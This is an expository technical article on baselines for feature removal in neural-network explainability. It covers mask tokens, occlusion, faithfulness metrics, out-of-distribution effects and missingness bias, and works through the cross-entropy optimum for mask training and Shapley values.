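# Learned mask tokens as baselines for feature removal in neural networks

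## Feature removal and the baselines it needs

Feature removal tests which parts of an input a neural network relied on to make a prediction. An analyst removes part of the input, such as a word, a patch of pixels or a column of a table, then runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The network still needs an input of the usual shape, so the analyst fills the gap with a substitute, called the baseline. Common baselines are zeros, black pixels and blank filler text. Training data rarely contains inputs altered in this way, so part of the change in the output may come from the unfamiliar baseline rather than the missing feature. A mask token is a baseline that the network has learned during training to treat as a placeholder for an unknown value.

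The scores from this procedure, called attributions, measure how much each feature of one input contributed to one prediction. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the journal Distill, writes the score of feature i for a network f and an input x as φᵢ(f, x). A large positive score means the feature pushed the output up, a large negative score means it pushed the output down, and a score near zero means it made little difference.

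Occlusion is the simplest way to compute such a score. The analyst removes one feature or region at a time and subtracts:

$$\phi_i = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ removed})_{\hat y}$$

Here ŷ is the class that the network predicts for the full input, and f(x)_ŷ is the probability it gives to that class. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. For a picture of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest internal feature responded to the text on the bodywork.

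Other methods remove many features at once. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), removes many random subsets of the features and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that work by removing features. These methods differ in which output they track and how they condense many outputs into one score per feature, but all of them need a way to remove a feature.

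### Why a removed feature needs a replacement

A network computes a fixed function of a fixed set of inputs. The classifier in the grey-square experiment took images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, which its first layer multiplied by weights. None of those numbers could be set to a value that meant "absent". Similarly, a model trained on a table with twelve columns needs twelve values to produce an output.

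Text models are a partial exception because they accept sentences of different lengths, so an analyst can delete a word instead of replacing it. But deletion moves the later words up one place and still replaces the original sentence with a different one, which may be ungrammatical or mean the opposite.

Covert and colleagues set two requirements for feature removal. Let S be the set of features that the analyst keeps. The output after removal should depend only on the values in S, so two inputs that agree on S must give the same result. When S includes every feature, the result should equal the model's ordinary prediction. Replacing the removed features with a constant meets both requirements, but it can still go wrong because the constant has a meaning of its own. The Distill article gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input and has correctly learned that very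 low blood sugar is dangerous. If an analyst "removes" the measurement by setting it to zero, the input describes a patient in mortal danger, and the model's output will reflect that.

### Tokens, embeddings and the mask token

The argument for mask tokens depends on how a network receives text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, in a table. Training sets the numbers in this table along with the network's other weights, and the later layers work only on the embeddings. An analyst can therefore remove a word by changing its embedding, substituting another token, or interfering with how the layers use that position.

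The table also has entries for symbols that no writer typed. The padding token fills short texts up to a common length so that the network can process several together. The mask token became widely known through *BERT* (2018), which describes a language model that learned by filling in blanks. The developers selected 15% of the tokens in each batch of text for prediction and replaced most of them with the mask token. In their example, the mask token replaces the last word of "my dog is hairy", and the model has to predict that word from the rest. Through this training, the mask token acquires an embedding that signals to the later layers that a position is occupied but its content is unknown, whereas a vector of zeros is not trained this way.

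A general language model usually becomes a sentiment classifier or a fact checker through fine-tuning, a second and shorter round of training on labelled examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the mask token never appears during fine-tuning. A classifier built on BERT was therefore trained with the token only while learning to guess missing words, not while learning the task whose predictions the analyst wants to explain.

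The idea also applies outside text. A network that receives an image as a grid of patches, or a table as a row of columns, can have a learned mask embedding that stands in for a patch or a column.

### Removal functions in common use

A removal function R takes an input x and a set A of features to remove, and returns the altered input R(x, A). Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, call it Replace, and describe the set by a string of ones and zeros with a one for each feature that stays. These are the usual choices:

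- Zero vector: every number in the removed feature, or in the removed token's embedding, becomes zero.
- Black or grey pixels: a constant colour covers the removed region.
- Dataset mean: the feature takes its average value over the training data.
- Blur: a filter smears the region until its details disappear.
- Noise: random values, for instance any valid pixel value with equal chance, take the place of the real ones.
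- Padding token: the symbol that normally fills up short texts stands in for the word.
- Deletion of the token: the word drops out and the sequence gets shorter.
- Attention masking: the word stays where it is, but the mechanism that passes information between positions skips it.
- Mask token: the learned symbol for unknown content takes the word's position.
- Generated content: a second model fills the gap with material that is plausible given the rest of the input.

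The literature on removal treats averaging the output over many plausible fillings of the last kind as a separate method, called conditional removal. Attention masking, despite its name, uses no mask token.

Some methods on the list do not fully remove a feature. Blur fails the first test of Covert and colleagues because a blurred region still depends on the original content; a mountain, for example, is still recognisable after blurring. The same objection applies to noise added to the original pixels, but not to noise that replaces them. Constant colours fail when the object is already that colour. A black square over a black object changes nothing, so occlusion gives the object a score of zero however much the network relied on it. The Distill article shows the same problem for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from the baseline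 to the real image.

Users can also end up with a removal function without choosing one. *Feature Ablation*, a routine in Captum, a software library for explaining models, replaces each feature with a baseline and reports the difference in output. If the user supplies no baseline, it uses zero.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to measure how important "not" is to a sentiment classifier's output for the five-word review "The film was not good". The analyst removes the word in three ways. The outputs below are made up for illustration.

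| Removal function | What the classifier receives | Probability of "negative" | Importance of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full review) | The film was not good | 0.95 | |
| Deletion of the token | The film was good | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Mask token | The film was (mask token) good | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Zero vector | The film was (zeros) good | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The classifier and the word are the same in every row, yet the word's importance ranges from 0.10 to 0.90. Deletion produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the score of 0.90 compares "not good" with "good". With the mask token, the missing word before "good" could be "not" or "very", so a classifier that has learned to handle the token should give an output between those for the two phrases. The 0.85 in the last row is harder to interpret. The classifier never trained on a position full of zeros, so its training didn't determine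 what it should output there.

The choice can also change which word looks most important. Suppose "good" scores 0.30 under all three functions. "Not" is then the most important word in the review under deletion and the mask token, but it ranks below "good" under the zero vector.

The problem with the zeros is that they are out-of-distribution, meaning that they don't come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the model trained. An input that does is in-distribution. For a fine-tuned model, Hase and colleagues take the fine-tuning data as the reference. By that standard, a mask token is also out-of-distribution for an ordinary BERT classifier, even though the token was common in BERT's first round of training. The same masked review can be out-of-distribution for one classifier and in-distribution for another that saw masked reviews while it learned the task.

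### Scoring an explanation by removal

Researchers also use removal to test existing attributions for faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with the words that human readers would mark as evidence. An explanation can look sensible to a reader even if it has little to do with how the model reached its prediction.

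Their two measures of faithfulness have become standard. Let T be the set of features that an explanation ranks highest, and let T̄ be all the others. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(R(x, \bar T))_{\hat y}$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(R(x, T))_{\hat y}$$

Sufficiency compares the model's confidence on the full input with its confidence when only the top features remain. Lower is better, because a small drop means the top features are enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness compares confidence on the full input with confidence when the top features are removed. Higher is better, because a large drop means the prediction depended on them. Since both metrics depend on how many features count as "top", researchers average over several cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and Hase and colleagues use the same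 cut-offs except 1%.

The scores are meaningful only relative to a reference, so the benchmark also reports them for random rankings of the words. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, compared with 0.081 for random rankings, and a sufficiency of 0.389, compared with 0.487. LIME is better on both measures, though by much less on sufficiency.

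Either measure can be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154, meaning the model was on average more confident with a few selected words than with the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence for the other answer, or a few words cut from a long text may be an odd input that happens to push the model to an extreme, but the score doesn't show which.

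Both formulas depend on the removal function. DeYoung and colleagues delete the words from the text, but the step is easy to overlook because their notation only subtracts the set of words from the input. In the example above, the single-word explanation "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90, 0.55 or 0.10, depending on R. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same formula, model and explanation if they use different removal functions.

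For images, the usual counterparts are the deletion and insertion curves from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from the image, most important first, and a small area under it indicates a good explanation. The insertion curve plots the same probability as pixels are added to an empty canvas in the same order, and a large area is good.

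Even within that one paper, the two curves use different baselines. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues paint regions in a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and the curve would hardly fall. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the outline of the inserted region can influence the classification. For example, a classifier may label an oval piece of picture on a grey background "balloon".

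*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts at the real image and tests the model close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary picture, all black in that paper, that is far from any real image. This preference favors the paper's own attribution method, which scores best on deletion, while RISE does better on insertion. Using deletion also only partly avoids the problem, because a full deletion curve ends at the bare baseline. The later part of the curve therefore depends on how the model handles mostly empty images, and it adds little to the area only if the curve drops steeply early on.

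## How ordinary baselines put inputs outside the training distribution

An occlusion score mixes two effects: the loss of whatever evidence the feature carried, and the classifier's response to an unfamiliar input. To separate them on paper, let x_S stand for the features that remain, and let g(x_S) be the output of an imaginary model that had learned to predict from those features alone. Then

$$f(x)_{\hat y} - f(R(x,A))_{\hat y} = \big[f(x)_{\hat y} - g(x_S)_{\hat y}\big] + \big[g(x_S)_{\hat y} - f(R(x,A))_{\hat y}\big]$$

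The first bracket is the lost information, and the second is the effect of the unfamiliar input. If the imaginary model gives "negative" the same 0.40 for the made-up review "The film was not good" as the classifier did with the mask token, the information lost by removing "not" contributes 0.55 to the word's score. The zero vector gave the word a score of only 0.10 because the classifier's odd response to the zeros cancelled the other 0.45. An unfamiliar baseline can therefore hide an important feature as well as make a trivial one look important.

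### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 76.68% of the original test images correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

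Hooker and colleagues then trained new copies of the network from scratch on images altered in the same way. These copies reached 63.53% accuracy, averaged over five runs. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, so lost information alone can't explain the original network's steep drop in accuracy. They conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has been trained to treat it that way.

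The retrained copies are different networks, which learned to work with scattered pixels. The 63-point difference between their drop of 13 points and the original drop of about 76 therefore measures how much better a network could have done with the same pixels. That is not quite the same as the error in an explanation of the first network, so the original drop can't simply be split into 13 points of lost information and 63 points of distortion.

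The same paper illustrates this difference more clearly with a small artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry any signal about the label. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those features had been important, but with retraining at each step it held steady until the researchers began removing the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that a test without retraining can give a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

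The formula used to generate the data allows another interpretation. All 16 features share a noise term about ten times as strong as the signal, so the linear model has to cancel that noise, and it can use the 12 signal-free features to do so. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation, so the original model did depend on them, even though they contain no information about the label by themselves. A retrained model cancels the noise with the remaining features, which reveals something about the data rather than about the model the analyst set out to explain.

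### What people expect an explanation to reflect

Hase and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that for one fixed model, the cause of the drop in confidence is clear, because the analyst replaced some features and the output changed. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data. f does not compute g, so the two brackets in the equation above don't correspond to two processes inside f.

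This causal point seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another, since any replacement causes whatever change follows it. Hase and colleagues therefore offer a different argument against out-of-distribution inputs. They use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than people expect. People who read an attribution expect it to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. They don't expect it to depend on the random seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training data, or on the model prior, the tendencies that come from the designer's choices before the model sees any data.

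Training data limits how much the seed and the prior affect the model's output on familiar inputs. The model has learned nothing about a symbol that never appeared in training, so the seed and the prior largely determine its output on that symbol.

One example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with the mask token. The word is the whole input, so every altered input is just the mask token. That token never appeared in the training data for this task, but every attribution depends on the classifier's output for it.

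Suppose two training runs differ only in their seed and agree on every real word. Both give "wonderful" a 0.98 probability of being positive and "dreadful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. For the lone mask token, the first run outputs 0.90 positive and the second 0.10. In the first run, "wonderful" gets an attribution of 0.08 and "dreadful" gets 0.88. In the second run, the two scores swap. An analyst would conclude that the first model relies on negative words and the second on positive words, although both models have learned the same thing about these words.

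This is an extreme case because nothing remains of the input. In a long review with one masked word, the other words still constrain the output. Seeds also affect predictions on ordinary inputs, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference is one of degree. BERT's pretraining also gives the mask token some meaning. The argument shows that arbitrary factors can enter an explanation, but how much they matter in practice has to be measured. As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including altered inputs in the model's training.

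### Five removal functions for text

In the same 2021 paper, they compared removal functions on models that had no such training. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later language model of the same design, on two datasets. In SNLI, the model decides how the second sentence in a pair relates to the first. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They trained ten copies of each model on each dataset, using different seeds.

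They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens with each removal function, so differences in accuracy should come from the function. The five functions were attention masking, the mask token, deletion, the zero vector, and conditional removal. For conditional removal, a pretrained BERT or RoBERTa supplied the replacement words, with ten samples per input. Using more samples, up to 100, did not improve accuracy in their tuning runs.

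Attention masking and the mask token did best. The table gives the largest lead of the better of these two over the third-best function.

| Model | Dataset | Largest lead over the third-best function, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 4.72 |

The weaker functions were often much further behind. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking. These two functions differ only in whether the remaining words keep their positions. Conditional removal was regularly more than 10 points behind the best function and took over ten times as long as the others. For models without special training, Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token.

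Their reasoning uses accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered inputs are. That works only if every removal function removes the same information. A removal function that does nothing would score perfectly, so its inputs would appear perfectly in-distribution. A replacement that leaks part of the original content would also score higher than it should. In images, for example, blurring causes less distortion than a plain colour but leaves some of the content visible.

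The objection does little to weaken the main comparison. A mask token and a zero vector are both constants that carry no information about the word they replace, and both keep the sentence at its original length. The gap of 10.45 points therefore can't come from leaked words, and the most likely explanation is that BERT handles the mask token better than zeros. Attention masking also hides the word completely.

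Accuracy is a less certain guide to conditional removal. This method fills gaps with real words from a generator, so its inputs may look more natural than a row of mask tokens. But when most of a sentence is missing, the generator has to supply much of the content, and the words it adds can be evidence for the wrong class. If "not" is removed from "The film was not good" and the generator replaces it with "very", the classifier receives an ordinary sentence and may well get the label wrong. Low accuracy could therefore come from incoherent text, misleading text or too few samples, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

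Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the top class the same. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy doesn't change, but an attribution computed from those probabilities changes by 0.40. A removal function can therefore do well in this comparison and still distort explanations.

### Blacked-out patches in images

The corresponding problem for images is called missingness bias, a term from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). It occurs when the method of removing features systematically distorts the model's predictions, beyond any effect of the lost information. Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers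 could remove a patch by dropping its token, while the remaining tokens kept their original positions. This is close to attention masking in text. ResNet-50 needs a complete image, so they painted the patches black instead.

In one experiment, researchers removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They used three orders: random, from the patches to which a ResNet-50's output was most sensitive to those to which it was least sensitive, and the reverse. In one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 changed its answer to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. With the same patches missing, ViT-S answered "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

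The same result held across the whole set. With half of each image removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black squares on a grid resemble a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the pattern of removal instead of the remaining picture. The vision transformer's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes, as they were for the full images.

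ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least sensitive patches were removed first. Those patches should have held little evidence, although sensitivity is only a rough guide to that. Jain and colleagues checked whether the new predictions still made sense by measuring how close they were to the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. When the vision transformer changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the original.

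The two networks in this comparison differ in architecture as well as in removal function. Even with black patches, the vision transformer was much less biased than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. So dropping tokens accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage, and the rest comes from the network itself.

Changing the color to the dataset average, a random color for each image or a random color for each pixel made little difference to the convolutional network's results. Larger patches and blur each reduced the bias somewhat. Other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and InceptionV3, had the same problem.

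To find out how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of patches that LIME ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the lists overlapped barely more than random lists would, so switching the baseline from black to white could give an almost unrelated explanation of the same prediction.

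For the vision transformer with dropped tokens, the explanations agreed perfectly because the calculation uses no replacement colour. Changing the colour therefore can't change the result, and the agreement doesn't show whether the explanations are right.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers removed the highest-ranked patches and recorded how often the prediction changed. They compared four rankings for each network: its own LIME explanation, one from a copy trained with another seed, one from the other type of network, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the prediction at about the same rate, because removing patches did so much damage on its own that a real explanation looked no better than a random one. On the vision transformer, the network's own explanation changed predictions fastest, followed by the one from the other seed, while the other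 two rankings had little effect.

The test uses the same removal function as LIME, so it can't prove that an explanation is correct in any wider sense. But it can show when a removal function makes explanations impossible to tell apart, as black patches did for ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, its own explanation did better than the other three. The same training made little difference to the vision transformer with dropped tokens.

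Painting over patches can still cause errors in vision transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a fine-tuned vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out patches away from the tumour changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. The errors lean towards "healthy" across the dataset, and they persist when the researchers avoid blacking out the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

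Black is a poor baseline for these scans because some of them already contain black patches. A black patch may therefore be familiar to the model as ordinary background and, like a blood sugar reading of zero, carry a meaning the analyst didn't intend. A scan with black patches scattered over the brain is still unusual as a whole, and both problems may contribute to the wrong diagnosis. An attribution method that relies on these outputs could give high importance to patches that have nothing to do with the tumour.

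### How the baseline changes the ranking of methods

The choice of baseline also affects which attribution methods appear best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used the deletion curve to score more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet images. They repeated the scoring with different baselines, including zeros, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed considerably between baselines, so a researcher could choose one that favoured a particular method.

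Part of this is unrelated to unfamiliar inputs, as Picard and colleagues show with a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, where wᵢ is the fixed weight of feature i. Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so removing features in order of wᵢxᵢ, largest first, gives the lowest (best) deletion score. For a linear model, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all produce that order with a zero baseline. So does multiplying each input by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that input.

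The paper's second result is for adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing the feature with noise. This changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, regardless of the feature's value, so the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency, which uses the gradient as the score, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, perform best in this case. For a linear model, both return the weights.

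That conclusion has the wrong sign. Adding positive noise to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output, so removing such features first gives the worst deletion score. The best order starts with the smallest weights, including any negative ones, which is the reverse of the saliency ranking. The broader point still holds, because an order based on wᵢ generally differs from one based on wᵢxᵢ.

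It also survives if noise replaces the feature, as it does in the paper's experiments. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so replacing feature i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) on average. Take two features with values 0.9 and 0.6 and weights 1 and 2:

| What happens to the feature | Average drop in output, first feature | Average drop in output, second feature | Feature to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
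| Zero replaces it | 0.9 | 1.2 | Second |
| Noise replaces it | 0.4 | 0.2 | First |

A linear model follows the same rule everywhere, so it doesn't behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs. Its feature rankings still change with the baseline because each baseline is a different reference point, so a change in rankings is not, on its own, evidence of an out-of-distribution problem. An analyst would still need a reason to choose one baseline over the others, even if the model handled it perfectly.

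For neural networks, Picard and colleagues therefore measured two properties of a baseline directly. The first is how much information it removes. They gradually replaced the image with the baseline and tracked the energy of the logits, the scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. They summarised this energy as the average logit over the dataset. The idea is that recognisable content raises the logits, so a low average means little content is left.

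The second property is how far the altered image is from the training data. The researchers measured the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and the nearest representation of a training image. A large distance means that the image is an outlier for that network. Internal representations matter here because an image can look odd to a person and ordinary to the network, or the other way round.

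Both measures are imperfect. A low average logit is only indirect evidence that information has been removed, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the average but not the prediction. The nearest-neighbour distance could miss the kind of error that Jain and colleagues found. If a network represents a photograph covered in black squares much as it represents a crossword puzzle, the nearest training image may be a real crossword. The distance would then be small, and the altered image would count as familiar even though the network had misclassified it.

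With those reservations, the results show a trade-off among the study's fixed baselines. Those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. Most of the baselines tested were also not neutral, because the network confidently assigned an image made entirely of the baseline to some class.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model keeps the image looking natural, but it can restore the evidence that the analyst wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an analyst removes the snow and a generator fills the space based on its surroundings, the generator may paint more snow.

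The distance measure also affects how to interpret the insertion curve, which starts from the baseline alone. On ResNet-50, insertion ranked the attribution methods much more consistently across baselines than deletion did, but on average 80% of the insertion score came from images that the researchers classed as out-of-distribution. They suggest that insertion rewards whichever method brings the image into distribution in the fewest steps. If so, the ranking is stable because every baseline helps or hinders the methods to a similar degree, and it may be weak evidence of which explanation is faithful.

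Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images closer to the training data, but its rankings were still unstable. On a vision transformer, deletion was just as unreliable, and insertion was less stable than on ResNet-50. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more consistent measure, but the result still depended on the baseline.

Picard and colleagues respond by optimising a separate baseline image for each network, which improves the trade-off without changing the network. But the trade-off applies to networks that were not trained with these baselines, and it may not hold after such training. The flat average colour that Hooker and colleagues used erases everything in the pixels it covers. It reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to near chance, but networks trained with it still classified most of the images correctly.

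## What a trained mask token computes

If a model trains on inputs with random features hidden by a mask token, its best possible output for a partly hidden input is the distribution of labels among all inputs that share the visible values. The imaginary model g(x_S), used earlier to separate lost information from the effect of an unfamiliar input, would give the same output. When a feature is masked, a model that reaches this optimum therefore changes its output only because it has lost the information in that feature.

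### Deriving the optimum

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on labelled inputs and puts the mask symbol in place of a random set of features each time. With S again as the set of visible features, F_y(x_S) is the probability that the model gives to class y. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Covert and colleagues work out which F makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

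$$L(F) = \mathbb{E}_{S,X,Y}\big[-\log F_Y(X_S)\big]$$

If the developer draws the masks independently of the inputs and labels, the average splits into one term for each set of visible features:

$$L(F) = \sum_S p(S)\; \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[-\log F_Y(X_S)\big]$$

Each term is now a separate prediction task. Take one set S and all the inputs that share the same visible values x_S. A share p(y | x_S) of them has label y, so their average loss is

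$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x_S)\log F_y(x_S) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x_S)\log p(y\mid x_S) + \sum_y p(y\mid x_S)\log\frac{p(y\mid x_S)}{F_y(x_S)}$$

The first sum on the right doesn't involve F, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when

$$F^*_y(x_S) = p(y\mid x_S)$$

Suppose that 40% of the reviews that fit the pattern "The film was (mask token) good" are negative. The model then minimises its loss by giving "negative" a probability of 0.40. A model that predicts a number and trains on squared error minimises its loss by predicting the average label among inputs with the same visible values.

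When every feature is hidden, x_S is empty and the optimal output is p(y), the frequency of each class in the training data. Mask training would therefore fix the sentiment-dictionary example, in which two training runs gave the lone mask token a 0.90 and a 0.10 probability of being positive. If half the words in the dictionary are positive, mask training pushes both outputs towards 0.5. At 0.5, "wonderful" and "dreadful" each get an attribution of 0.48 in both runs. For longer texts, the number of mask tokens still reveals the text's length, so the model should output the class frequencies among reviews of that length when a review is fully masked.

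The derivation relies on three conditions. First, the masks must be independent of the inputs. Otherwise the loss wouldn't split into separate terms, and the position of a mask would itself be a clue to the label. Second, every set of visible features that the analyst plans to test must have some chance of appearing in training. Third, the model needs enough capacity and data to learn what to predict for each set. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and a 200-word review has far more than any training run could cover, so a real network has to generalise from the masks it trained on to the others.

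The mask symbol must also differ from every real value. For example, suppose feature A is 0 or 1 with equal chance, feature B equals A with probability 0.9, and the label equals A. Suppose also that training hides A half the time and replaces it with 0. If B is 1 and the input for A is 0, that 0 may be a real value, in which case the label is 0, or a mask, in which case the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Masks are ten times as common as real zeros here, so the model's best prediction is a probability of 0.82 for label 1, which is wrong in both cases.

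Covert and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. The developer can choose a symbol that never occurs in the data, or give the model an extra input that lists which features are visible. A text model's mask token is already such a symbol, because ordinary text doesn't contain it.

### Training on another model's outputs

An analyst may want to explain an existing model f that never trained with masks. One option is to train a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce f's outputs from partly hidden inputs. The training target is then f(x) instead of the label. With G for the surrogate, the average cross-entropy for one set of visible values is

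$$-\sum_y \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(X)\mid x_S\big]\,\log G_y(x_S)$$

This has the same form as before, with f's average output in place of the label shares, so the optimum is

$$G^*(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid x_S\big] = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\, f(x_S, x_{\bar S})$$

Here x_S̄ stands for the values of the hidden features. This is conditional removal, which weights each possible set of hidden values by its probability given the visible features. An ideal surrogate gives the result in a single run, without generating any of those values.

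The two optima coincide if f gives the true label probabilities, f_y(x) = p(y | x), because averaging p(y | x) over plausible completions gives p(y | x_S). They also coincide if f's errors cancel out over the completions. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose f returns B in the small dataset, although the label equals A. With A hidden and B = 1, a model trained on labels should output 0.9, whereas a surrogate should output 1, as f does. The surrogate reproduces f's mistakes, which is usually what an analyst explaining f needs.

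Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how close a real surrogate comes to this optimum. Their model f used ten yes/no features, mostly about other drugs, to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. With so few possible inputs, they could estimate the conditional averages directly from matching records. They scored each method by the mean squared difference between f's output on the full input and the method's output on part of it. Even a perfect method can't reach zero, because the visible features don't fully determine f's output.

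The best achievable error was 0.0436. A surrogate that used −1 as its mask symbol reached 0.0441, while filling the gaps with values from randomly chosen records gave 0.0634. On images of handwritten digits, the surrogate's error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0448 for random records. The best achievable error for the digits is unknown, so we can't tell how close the surrogate came to it.

Conditional removal also has theoretical support. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given data distribution, it is the only way to extend f to partial inputs that obeys the laws of probability. Other removal functions can obey the same laws, but for different data distributions. A zero baseline, for example, is consistent with a distribution in which every feature is always zero.

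### Removing one of two related features

The dataset with A and B shows how much the removal function matters even when the model gives sensible outputs on every input. Suppose the unmasked model returns A, which is always the correct label. On the input A = B = 1, it outputs 1.

With a zero baseline for A, the model receives A = 0 and B = 1 and returns 0, so the output falls by 1. As with the blood sugar reading, zero is a real value here. If the analyst draws A at random without looking at B, A is 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5, a drop of 0.5. An ideal mask token uses the correlation between A and B. Of all cases, 45% have A = B = 1 and 5% have A = 0 and B = 1, so A is 1 in 90% of the cases with B = 1. The output is then 0.9, a drop of 0.1.

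Removing B changes nothing under any of the three functions. With the mask token, occlusion therefore gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0, although knowing both features raises the output from 0.5 to 1. The scores leave out most of that increase because B can largely substitute for A. If B were an exact copy of A, both scores would be zero. A low occlusion score from an ideal mask token means that the other features make up for the loss, and the model may still rely heavily on the removed feature.

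Shapley values avoid this by removing features in combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are features, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

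where N is the set of all features and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula reveals the features one at a time, records how much feature i changes the output when its turn comes, and averages over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

With the mask token, A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after B, an average of 0.3. B adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after A, an average of 0.2.

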